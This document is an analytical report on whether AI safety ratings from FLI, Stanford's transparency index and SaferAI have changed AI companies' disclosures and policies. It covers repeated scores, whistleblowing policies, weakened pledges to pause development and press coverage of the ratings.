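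Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that a new tracker, which tests the models themselves, had found large differences in how they behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This makes it less likely that open-weight developers get bad grades only because raters ask for corporate paperwork, though it doesn't settle anything about Mistral in particular.

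Mistral has a stronger case when it says that FLI overlooks a benefit of openness. FLI gives companies some credit for giving outside researchers access to models, but none of its 37 indicators covers whether a company's products concentrate power in a few hands. FLI lists concentration of power among the harms that its current-harms domain fails to capture. A rater concerned about this could reasonably add an indicator for it, and Mistral might do well on it, but the company would still have no published safety framework.

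FLI advises Mistral to publish a framework and a governance structure, improve its benchmark results, and engage with existential safety, which FLI says Mistral's leaders downplay and sometimes dismiss. It does not ask Mistral to keep its weights private. Mistral is unlikely to accept the advice on existential safety. In *'A cover for the negligence'*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called the American debate over AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down. Mensch was not replying to the grade, but his remarks suggest that Mistral disagrees with FLI's whole view of the risks, and that a fairer set of indicators would not resolve the disagreement.

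### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI acted much more aggressively against some of its critics in 2025, when it subpoenaed The Midas Project, Encode and several other nonprofits, legally demanding documents or testimony. It issued the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who was suing it over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Public accounts don't connect the subpoenas to a grade.

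Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded information about the group's funding and its conversations about the restructuring, including those with journalists and former employees. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had also asked for Encode's private messages about SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, which Encode had supported. Both saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate critics, and both denied that Musk was behind their organisations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

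Earlier that year, The Midas Project (2025) had examined whether sixteen companies kept the safety promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and concluded that they had fallen short. But the explanations from Johnston and Kwon both centre on the restructuring and the lawsuit, so it would be wrong to count the subpoenas as a reply to that assessment. The subpoenas could still affect ratings indirectly, because answering one takes time and legal fees, and a small nonprofit that has had to do so may be more cautious about criticising a large company again.

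## What repeated scores show

Many scores have risen from one edition to the next, as we would expect if ratings lead companies to improve. But raters have also changed their questions, their judges and the companies they include, and any of these changes can move a score even if the company has done nothing new.

### The 2024 rise in transparency scores

The FMTI has the longest record. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

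*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) scored eight developers for the second time. All eight had improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon gained 29, while OpenAI gained only one. This rise is easier to interpret than the fall that followed, because the team kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each point.

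The team switched from searching public documents to asking companies for reports. A company knows its own documents better than an outside researcher, so it could gain points without publishing anything new. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted new information separately. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points the 2024 average would have been about 44, so new disclosure accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. The other seven points could come from older information the researchers had missed, newer models, or the change in which developers took part.

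The team assessed the same AI21 model, Jurassic-2, both times. Between the two editions, AI21 published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and reported the carbon emissions from training it. About half of its points in 2024 came from new information. Its score rose by 50 points and the public learned much more about an existing model, but the rise is not evidence that AI21 changed how it trains or tests models.

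Some of the new points also took little effort to earn. The average score on data labour, meaning the treatment of the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of that came from three developers stating that they used no outside workers, and without those three the 2024 figure would be 36%. OpenAI's one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate. Scores showed no such progress where disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits, and the average for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%.

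Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the index, "in tandem with other interventions", drives improvements in transparency, though in their abstract they say only that it "likely contributes". The claim is convincing for the new disclosures, because companies published much of this information in reports they wrote to answer the FMTI's questions. Writer, for example, reported that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity, a figure it probably wouldn't have published in the spring of 2024 if nobody had asked for it.

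Other pressures may explain why companies agreed to answer. Some developers told the team that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Several had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and the European Union was about to require some disclosures. AI21, at least, saw a commercial benefit and told potential customers that its high score distinguished it from its competitors in a crowded market.

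### Why the 2025 fall exaggerates the retreat

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition. Its headline is accurate for most of the companies in the index, but the 17-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much less transparent they became.

The team had rewritten most of the test. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would have to disclose something useful. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. A company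 that published an identical document in both years could therefore lose the point. The team also relaxed a few other requirements.

The list of companies changed too. Five developers left the index, including the two highest scorers of 2024, and four joined. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four that joined averaged 21.5 (DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each). The overall average would have fallen sharply even if every other company had kept its score.

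A fairer comparison uses only the nine companies that the team scored in both years.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
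| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Mean of these nine** | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| **Mean of all companies scored** | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

Among these nine companies, the mean change was −6.1 points and the median was −6. Nearly two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore came from the team scoring a different set of companies.

The median better represents a typical company, because a few very large changes pull the mean in both directions. Without IBM, the mean fall would be almost 11 points. How companies reported also matters. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the FMTI team had to compile them in 2025. If we leave both companies out, the mean fall shrinks to about two points, while the median stays at six.

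A six-point fall is small enough that the harder questions could explain all of it, so we can't tell from the scores whether the typical company became less open. Comparing the nine companies on only the nine unchanged indicators would avoid the problem of new questions, but nine yes-or-no answers per company would provide little evidence.

The differences between companies are more informative than the average, since all nine were scored on the same new indicators. Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later. The new indicators are unlikely to explain a gap that large, even if they suited IBM better. Meta and OpenAI also scored lower in 2025 than in 2023, when they couldn't submit reports of their own. The mean for the six companies scored all three times rose from 35.8 to 53.8 and then fell to 43, so as a group they kept some of their earlier gain.

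### What companies stopped disclosing

The companies' documents are better evidence than their scores that some companies began to disclose less. Wan and colleagues compared what companies disclosed on the same subjects in 2024 and 2025, and found several cases in which a company had stopped giving information.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also said less about how it enforces its rules for users. For GPT-4, it described a mix of human reviewers and automated systems, with penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. In the corresponding document for o3, the team found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to use the image-generation tool when a request may break the rules.

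Meta reported training Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of prohibited behaviours like the one it had published for Llama 2.

Companies may continue the disclosures they make for a rater or drop them within a year. In 2024, AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), but it gave no figure for its next model. It also stopped publishing its carbon emissions, which it had first reported for the 2024 index. Writer also first published its emissions for that index, and it continued to report them in 2025.

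Most of these companies released a new flagship model and told the public less about it than about the old one, but did not withdraw anything they had already published. Mistral also changed how it released its flagship. The team assessed a model with downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so the company lost points on more than disclosure.

Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples and do not say how many there were. They also found new disclosures in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and the team credits the index with prompting some of them to do so. IBM disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the sample answers the team sent out, which is good evidence that the team influenced at least how IBM presented its information.

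### Four editions of FLI's grades

The table gives FLI's overall grades, with the underlying scores in brackets.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
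| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |
| **Indicators** | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| **Panellists** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average score of the six original companies rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before falling to 1.63. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta score higher now than in 2024, while Z.ai and xAI score lower.

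The largest increase in that average came between the first two editions, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also made the largest changes to its method. OpenAI's grade for current harms shows how much such changes can affect a score. The *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave OpenAI a D+. That edition included two leaderboards for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI's models did particularly badly on them. FLI replaced the leaderboards with two other security tests for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and OpenAI's grade rose to a B. FLI then dropped those tests as well, and the grade fell to a C-. OpenAI released new models during this period, so some of the movement may be real, but nobody can separate it from the effect of changing the tests.

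The last two editions are easier to compare because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The panel changed more, with two members leaving and one joining.

Between these editions OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, by 0.07, but its grade stayed at C. If all seven panellists had graded OpenAI in every domain, they would have given it 42 grades, and lowering about four of those by a single step would produce its 0.03 drop. The new panel could easily account for that.

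Meta and xAI moved much further. Meta gained 0.22 and rose from sixth place to fourth. Its grades improved in four domains and fell in current harms. Its biggest gain was in information sharing, after it answered FLI's survey for the first time. Its more detailed safety framework also earned it a better grade. xAI lost 0.52, about 17 times as much as OpenAI, and fell from a D to an F.

Even a fall as large as xAI's may reflect less disclosure rather than worse safety practices. FLI reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, but xAI had not answered the survey in which FLI asks companies about their safety teams.

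Another reason for caution is that scores near the bottom of the scale can apparently move by half a point without an equally large change in what a company does. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in December 2025 and fell back to 0.47 seven months later, although DeepSeek has never answered the survey. Z.ai's score rose and fell in the same two editions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the panel commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. This may explain part of the rise, but it doesn't explain the fall, because the institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation in 2026 too.

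The panel may also have become stricter, expecting more as the models became more dangerous. Grades for risk assessment fell at six of the eight companies between December 2025 and July 2026, although FLI used the same six indicators. OpenAI's grade fell from a B to a C+, yet FLI now describes it as the leader in that domain. The six companies may instead have become worse at testing their models during those seven months.

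FLI could make its record more useful with little extra work. Four panellists, Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj, have served on all four panels. If FLI published a separate average of these four panellists' grades, readers could see whether a score had moved because the judges changed, and each person's grades would stay confidential.

### SaferAI's scores for written frameworks

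SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 ratings are hard to compare because it scored companies out of five in October 2024 but had switched to percentages by July 2025, as Semafor reported. Anthropic then received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse than in the first ratings, but the new method may explain that. xAI's change is clearer because it scored zero in 2024, which means much the same on either scale. By July 2025 it had at least written down some commitments that SaferAI could assess.

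Comparisons within the newer method look more reliable. In the full study by Stelling and colleagues, the scores for Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind were within one point of the July figures. The score for a company that copied its peers' best practices varied slightly more, from 51% to 54% between versions of the study (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A change of two or three points is therefore too small to count as progress.

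SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, the same month FLI published its panel's grades for the same kind of document. FLI's grade for Anthropic's framework has risen with every edition, from D+ to C, then C+, and now B-. Meta's rose from F in 2024 to C- in 2026. Google DeepMind's rose from D- to C+ and then slipped to C.

These grades suggest that companies write fuller frameworks than they did in 2024, but a fuller framework can still contain a weaker commitment. In the edition that gave Anthropic a B-, the Future of Life Institute criticised it for retreating from its commitment to pause development and urged it to reverse the change. The panel averages many qualities into one grade, so more detail on risk assessment can outweigh the loss of a commitment that some readers would consider the most important in the document.

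### Why large companies score in the middle

Wan and colleagues proposed that large companies avoid the bottom of the ratings without seeking the top. They based this on five members of the Frontier Model Forum, which all scored between 31 and 46 points in 2025.

The earlier scores give this idea some support. In 2023 the same five companies ranged from Amazon's 12 to Meta's 54, a spread of 42 points. The spread narrowed to 19 points in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon, which had the most to gain from escaping the bottom, rose by 29 points by 2024 and kept almost all of that increase in 2025. Meta and OpenAI lost their high positions and apparently did not think regaining them was worth the effort. But extreme scores often move towards the middle when a measurement is repeated, so the narrowing alone is weak evidence of what the companies wanted.

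The idea fits companies outside the Forum less well. IBM, a large company, scored 95, the highest score in the history of the index. Alibaba and xAI, also large, scored 26 and 14. Being large evidently doesn't stop a developer from seeking a top score or make it avoid a low one.

Selling to other businesses explains IBM's score better than IBM's size does, but it doesn't explain why Amazon, which Wan and colleagues classify as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

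The five companies may also score alike because they have similar information they want to withhold and similar resources for writing policies. As a group, they did considerably worse than other companies on the data and computing power behind their models, and slightly better on matters such as usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. A company that withholds most of its training details but documents its products carefully will score near the middle, whether or not it cares about its rank.

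The reasons companies gave the FMTI team fit this explanation. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google said that publishing its use of computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that details about its training data could help people corrupt that data. A company that simply didn't want to do the work could give the same reasons, but they concern the drawbacks of particular disclosures, not the company's rank.

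IBM earned all 34 of the points on which OpenAI and Anthropic did so badly, so companies clearly can disclose that much. Disclosure may also have been easier for IBM, because a company whose model cost $10 million has less to lose by explaining how it built the model than one that has spent far more to stay ahead of its rivals.

The claim that large companies have little reason to seek the top of the rankings is more plausible than the claim that they avoid the bottom. xAI is an obvious exception to the second claim. It tied for last place in the 2025 FMTI, stopped answering FLI's survey the following spring and then received an F.

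## Policy changes that followed criticism

A score can rise without any change inside a company, so changes to company policies are better evidence of influence. Several companies have changed a policy soon after a rater or watchdog criticised it. Deciding whether the critic deserves credit means asking whether the criticism came first, whether the change matches what the critic wanted, what reason the company gave, what else could explain the change, and whether it lasted.

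A claim of influence that fails either of the first two questions is probably wrong. But passing both is only weak evidence of influence, because raters often ask for the same things as employees and lawmakers.

### Whistleblowing policies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies partly on whether they publish their whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report safety concerns and what protection they get. In July 2025, it found that only OpenAI, out of seven developers, had published its full policy.

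OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before FLI released the first grades in its index. The criticism that preceded the policy came from OpenAI's own staff. Employees had resigned over safety, and agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company had caused a public dispute. In June 2024 this grew into a campaign for a "right to warn" the public about dangers. The employees are therefore much more likely than any rater to have prompted the policy. OpenAI issued a new version in January 2026, the month California's SB 53 took effect.

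Anthropic's response is stronger evidence that ratings change what developers do. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) placed the company a tier below OpenAI because only fragments of its policy were public. Anthropic answered FLI's survey for the first time that autumn. In December FLI reported that Anthropic had shared more details of its policy and promised to release a public version soon. FLI's next edition cites a public version from March 2026, so Anthropic had kept the promise by then.

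SB 53 could explain some of this. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and monthly updates on what happens to their reports. But the provisions that FLI summarises don't require developers to publish their policies. The European Union's code of practice for large models mentions putting the policy on a website, but only as an example of how to keep workers informed. The law therefore gave Anthropic a reason to get its policy in order, but left publication, which FLI had asked for, optional.

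Anthropic may also have wanted to match OpenAI, and it had long promised in its safety framework to let staff report violations. Still, the company made a specific promise to the rater that had marked it down, and kept it. A rating is more likely to have made a difference in this case than in the others here, although it affected what outsiders could read.

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of nine companies with a public policy, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI also scored the quality of each policy out of 10, using survey answers as well as public documents. Google's policy scored 5.6, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4, so poor quality is unlikely to be why Google keeps its policy private. Google described the policy in its survey answers, which FLI publishes, and may think that is enough.

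FLI had also advised Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies. None had done so seven months later, and FLI repeated the advice to all three.

A company can publish a good policy and still treat its critics badly. Meta told FLI that it was writing new procedures for reporting catastrophic risks. At the same time, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

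### Anthropic's missing commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic and several other developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that tracks such promises. The missing promises included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

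Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in The Midas Project's thread on X that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance". He said the company was working on a fix.

Anthropic restored the White House commitments to their earlier place on the page within six months of the complaint, though the exact date is unclear. A version from 19 November 2024 listed them fourth among eight sets of promises, and by 28 August 2025 they were fourth again.

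This case has the most direct link between critic and company. A senior Anthropic executive replied publicly to the watchdog and promised to fix the problem it had raised. Anthropic might have found the problem on its own, but the government was unlikely to point it out, since President Trump had by then revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

However, the effect may have been small. If Clark was right, Anthropic followed the commitments throughout and only a web page changed. The Midas Project achieved much more if the company had meant to drop the commitments quietly, but the public record doesn't show whether it had.

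The Midas Project also had an easier task than most raters because it pointed to one missing item, which anybody could check and Anthropic could quickly restore. A company that receives a C for governance has no such obvious fix.

### New frameworks at xAI and Meta

xAI released a draft safety framework in February 2025, four months after SaferAI gave the company a score of zero. The timing alone might suggest that the rating prompted the framework.

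But at the Seoul summit in May 2024, five months before the rating, xAI and other developers had already pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. That pledge explains the timing better than the rating does.

The pledge doesn't fully explain xAI's framework, because Mistral signed the same pledge and still had no framework in July 2026. Embarrassment over a score of zero may be part of why xAI kept its pledge when Mistral didn't, but that is only a guess, and no known statement from xAI supports it.

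xAI replaced the draft with a final version on 20 August 2025, a month after SaferAI and FLI had both given it poor marks. The new version included numerical thresholds, such as one for the model's performance on a test with restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Again there are other explanations. The European Union's rules for large models had begun to apply that month, and a company that publishes a draft usually means to finish it.

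The framework is still in place, but it may not constrain xAI very much. The company promises to shut a system down completely in some emergencies. Yet FLI's panel found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, and xAI says the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI has put a policy in writing, as SaferAI wanted, but there is no sign so far that it releases models differently as a result.

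In December 2025, FLI advised Meta to clarify who decides about safeguards and to take the most severe risks more seriously. Meta issued a much fuller framework on 7 April 2026, in time for FLI's July edition. The framework named two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who decide whether a model is ready for release. Meta also added "loss of control" to the risks it covers and promised to publish a report on the dangers of each major new model.

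Meta's framework matches FLI's advice quite well, but parts of it match SB 53 better. Meta promises employees a way to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses exactly the same phrase, so whoever drafted that passage was evidently working from the statute rather than FLI's recommendations.

Meta had also reorganised its leadership, and FLI's panel noticed that the company's attitude to advanced AI changed afterwards. FLI may have influenced the new managers, but there is no evidence that it did. Meta had enough reason to rewrite its framework even without pressure from FLI, because it faced a new law and had new people in charge.

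The framework was less than two months old when FLI stopped collecting evidence, so it is too early to say whether the changes will last. Not all of them were improvements. In December, FLI praised Meta for its "clear thresholds", but in July it asked Meta to make its thresholds measurable and noted that the new framework contains no specific ones for chemical and biological risks.

### Advice that companies did not take

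Looking only at policies that changed makes raters seem more influential than they are. The eight companies that FLI advised in its December 2025 report are a fairer sample, because FLI reviewed all of them again seven months later.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported in December 2025 that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, and said this could help the company catch up with the leaders. The plan may not have been new, since Z.ai had told FLI in July 2025 that it already had an internal one. In July 2026 Z.ai still had only an internal strategy and no published safety framework, although FLI had specifically asked for one. FLI's panel gave it an F for existential safety both times. The plan may exist and may even be good, but outsiders can't verify either while it is unpublished.

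The leading companies also did not follow some of the advice. In December the Future of Life Institute (FLI) urged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to define their danger thresholds in measurable terms, so that outsiders could tell when a model had crossed one. It repeated the advice to all three in July. OpenAI had not revised its framework since April 2025, before three of FLI's four editions came out, so it can't have revised the framework in response to those three. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026 and said more about misaligned models and internal use, but its thresholds remained qualitative, and FLI still could not tell who had the power to stop a release.

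In December FLI criticised Anthropic for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest risk assessment. Such a trial measures how much an AI model helps people to do something harmful, such as making a weapon. In July FLI found that none of the nine companies had run one for the models it examined.

Companies acted on some of the advice. Meta rewrote its framework and answered the survey. FLI had also wanted more independent scrutiny of Anthropic, which has since promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The review will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its models are safe. A new Illinois law requires independent audits regardless of that promise.

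Most of the advice that companies took was about documents and disclosure, as one would expect if ratings put a little pressure on them. A policy team can publish a document without asking anyone else to give something up, whereas an uplift trial costs money and may delay a release.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The most important policy changes of this period loosened safety commitments. In July 2026 FLI concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to hold back models that became too dangerous. The table compares the passages from the companies' frameworks that FLI cites.

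| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax its requirements if a rival is less careful | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" | First, a response "may involve" a hold; then no such promise | During 2025 |
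| Anthropic | Pause whenever its models outgrow its safety measures | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" | February 2026 |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold and "Do not release" at the high one | "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" | April 2026 |

The wording supports FLI in three of the four cases. Anthropic originally promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under its new policy, that promise no longer applies in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Meta had one firm commitment to stop, which it replaced with a commitment to take precautions. Google DeepMind no longer promises to hold a model back, though it still could, because an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before a public release.

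FLI's case against OpenAI is weaker. FLI compares an old rule about releasing models with a new rule about developing them, so the two quotations don't show that one replaced the other. OpenAI now allows itself to release a highly capable model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which may not be very different from requiring a "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI is also the only one of the four that still promises to halt development at a defined level of danger.

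OpenAI did weaken its framework in another way, by allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use this exception, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions would make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

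Anthropic has given the fullest explanation. It argues in the new policy that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that strict limits on one company could be counterproductive. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's exception rests on similar reasoning. FLI records no explanation from Google DeepMind or Meta.

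The argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops while others continue, the danger remains and that developer loses its influence over what happens next. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable largely because it didn't depend on what they did.

The AI Safety Newsletter issue *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* offers the less flattering explanation that AI companies weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses money.

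In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has expressed support for a pause. But as FLI points out, they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

SB 53 may have played a part too, because a company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. This could apply to Anthropic and Meta, which changed their policies after the law took effect, but not to OpenAI, which changed its policy before the law passed.

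The four companies weakened some of their most important promises even though FLI had graded their frameworks since 2024. This is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that ratings have a strong influence. FLI's grade for Anthropic's framework even rose in the next edition of the index.

FLI had not clearly asked the companies to keep these promises. Its main recommendations to the four in December 2025 don't mention pausing, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already softened their wording by then. FLI asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pledges only in July 2026. Anthropic still described the February version as its current policy on 23 July, but that was only a few weeks later, too soon to judge the effect of FLI's request.

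Criticism of broken promises may even lead companies writing their first framework to keep it vague. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for having no published framework, but they were not accused of retreating because they had no framework to retreat from.

### What raters and company staff say

Readers can't tell from a policy what happened in the meetings where the company wrote it, so testimony from people who were there would help. But most of the available testimony comes from the raters.

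Tegmark told Axios that FLI's survey was affecting companies' internal discussions. He presumably hears things from people inside these companies that outsiders don't, but his remark included no specific company, discussion or decision. A company could also discuss the survey only to decide how to fill it in.

The FMTI team gave a more specific account, reporting that companies built internal processes for the 2024 index. The team had worked directly with these companies, so it was well placed to see how they prepared their reports, but much less able to see whether anyone trained or tested a model differently. Its account therefore supports a claim about disclosure, which is also where the repeated scores provide the best evidence of influence.

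No employee of a rated company appears to have said publicly that a grade led it to change a safety practice. Among company staff, Jack Clark comes closest to confirming that outside criticism had an effect, but he was responding to a watchdog's complaint about a web page. Kaplan explained a far more important change by pointing to competitors.

A company's silence about whether ratings influenced its policies is only weak evidence that they had no effect. Crediting a critic invites more criticism, and employees may not be free to describe internal debates. But companies do sometimes acknowledge legal pressure. Anthropic states on its website that it uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. According to FLI, the framework also covers the risks of cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's voluntary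 policy leaves out.

FLI could easily get better testimony by adding one question to its 35-question survey. It could ask each company which policies the company had changed since the last edition and whether FLI's advice was a reason. Companies might flatter FLI or decline to answer, but a named policy and a date would give outsiders something to check.

### The cases compared

In this table, "criticism" means criticism from a rater or watchdog unless it says otherwise.

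| Case | Did criticism come first? | Does the change match it? | Company's stated reason | Other explanations | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy | No; employees' criticism did | Yes, it matches the employees' demands | None found | Pressure from staff | Yes, with an update in January 2026 |
| Anthropic publishes its whistleblowing policy | Yes | Yes, closely | None found | SB 53, the EU code, OpenAI's example | Yes, as of mid-2026 |
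| Anthropic restores its White House commitments | Yes | Yes, exactly | The removal was a mistake | Anthropic might have noticed by itself | At least until August 2025 |
| xAI publishes a safety framework | Yes, but the Seoul pledge came earlier | Partly | None found | The Seoul deadline, EU rules | Yes, though it may constrain little |
| Meta expands its framework | Yes | Partly | None found | SB 53, new leadership | Too early to tell |
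| Z.ai develops an existential-risk plan | Yes | No, because nothing is public | The field is changing fast and much is uncertain | It may have had a plan already | Still unpublished in July 2026 |
| Four companies weaken their pledges to pause | No; FLI asked for the pledges back only afterwards | No, it is the opposite of what FLI wants | Competition (Anthropic and OpenAI); none found for the others | Profit, legal risk | No known reversal by late July 2026 |

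## How journalists and lawmakers use the ratings

A rating might also change a company indirectly, if journalists make a bad grade embarrassing or lawmakers turn a rater's criticism into a legal duty. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies. Few people will read its 2026 report, which is about 120 pages long, so most of that pressure has to come through the press.

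### What journalists took from FLI's index

Reuters covered the December 2025 edition under a headline about AI companies failing to meet global standards. The story included no grades, so readers couldn't learn from it that Anthropic came first or Alibaba Cloud last. A story in which every company does badly also puts little competitive pressure on executives, because no company looks worse than its rivals.

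Other outlets did single out companies, with varying accuracy. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), which Fortune republished from Tech Brew, listed all eight companies in order. Its headline named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst possible grades, publicity that could embarrass a company. But the headline described the whole rating as an "existential safety index", when existential safety is one of six domains, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also received an F in that domain.

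The Independent promised in its headline to reveal the "most harmful" AI, though FLI hadn't identified one. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest overall grade, but that grade also covers governance and disclosure, so a company can come last without having done the most harm. The Independent also attributed the assessment to experts at FLI, although the graders were outsiders.

Euronews took the first half of its headline from a remark by Max Tegmark, FLI's president, not from the panel's findings. But Davies's article, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, gave more detail about individual companies than the other three. It reported, for example, that the panel had faulted OpenAI for lobbying against state safety laws and Google DeepMind for paying its outside testers.

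By July 2026 part of the press had shifted its focus from the companies' bad grades to their retreat from safety pledges. Axios led with this, as did a short public-radio item, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The four companies had changed the relevant policies at different times, in public documents. FLI set the four changes side by side, which gave journalists a pattern to report that had little to do with the grades.

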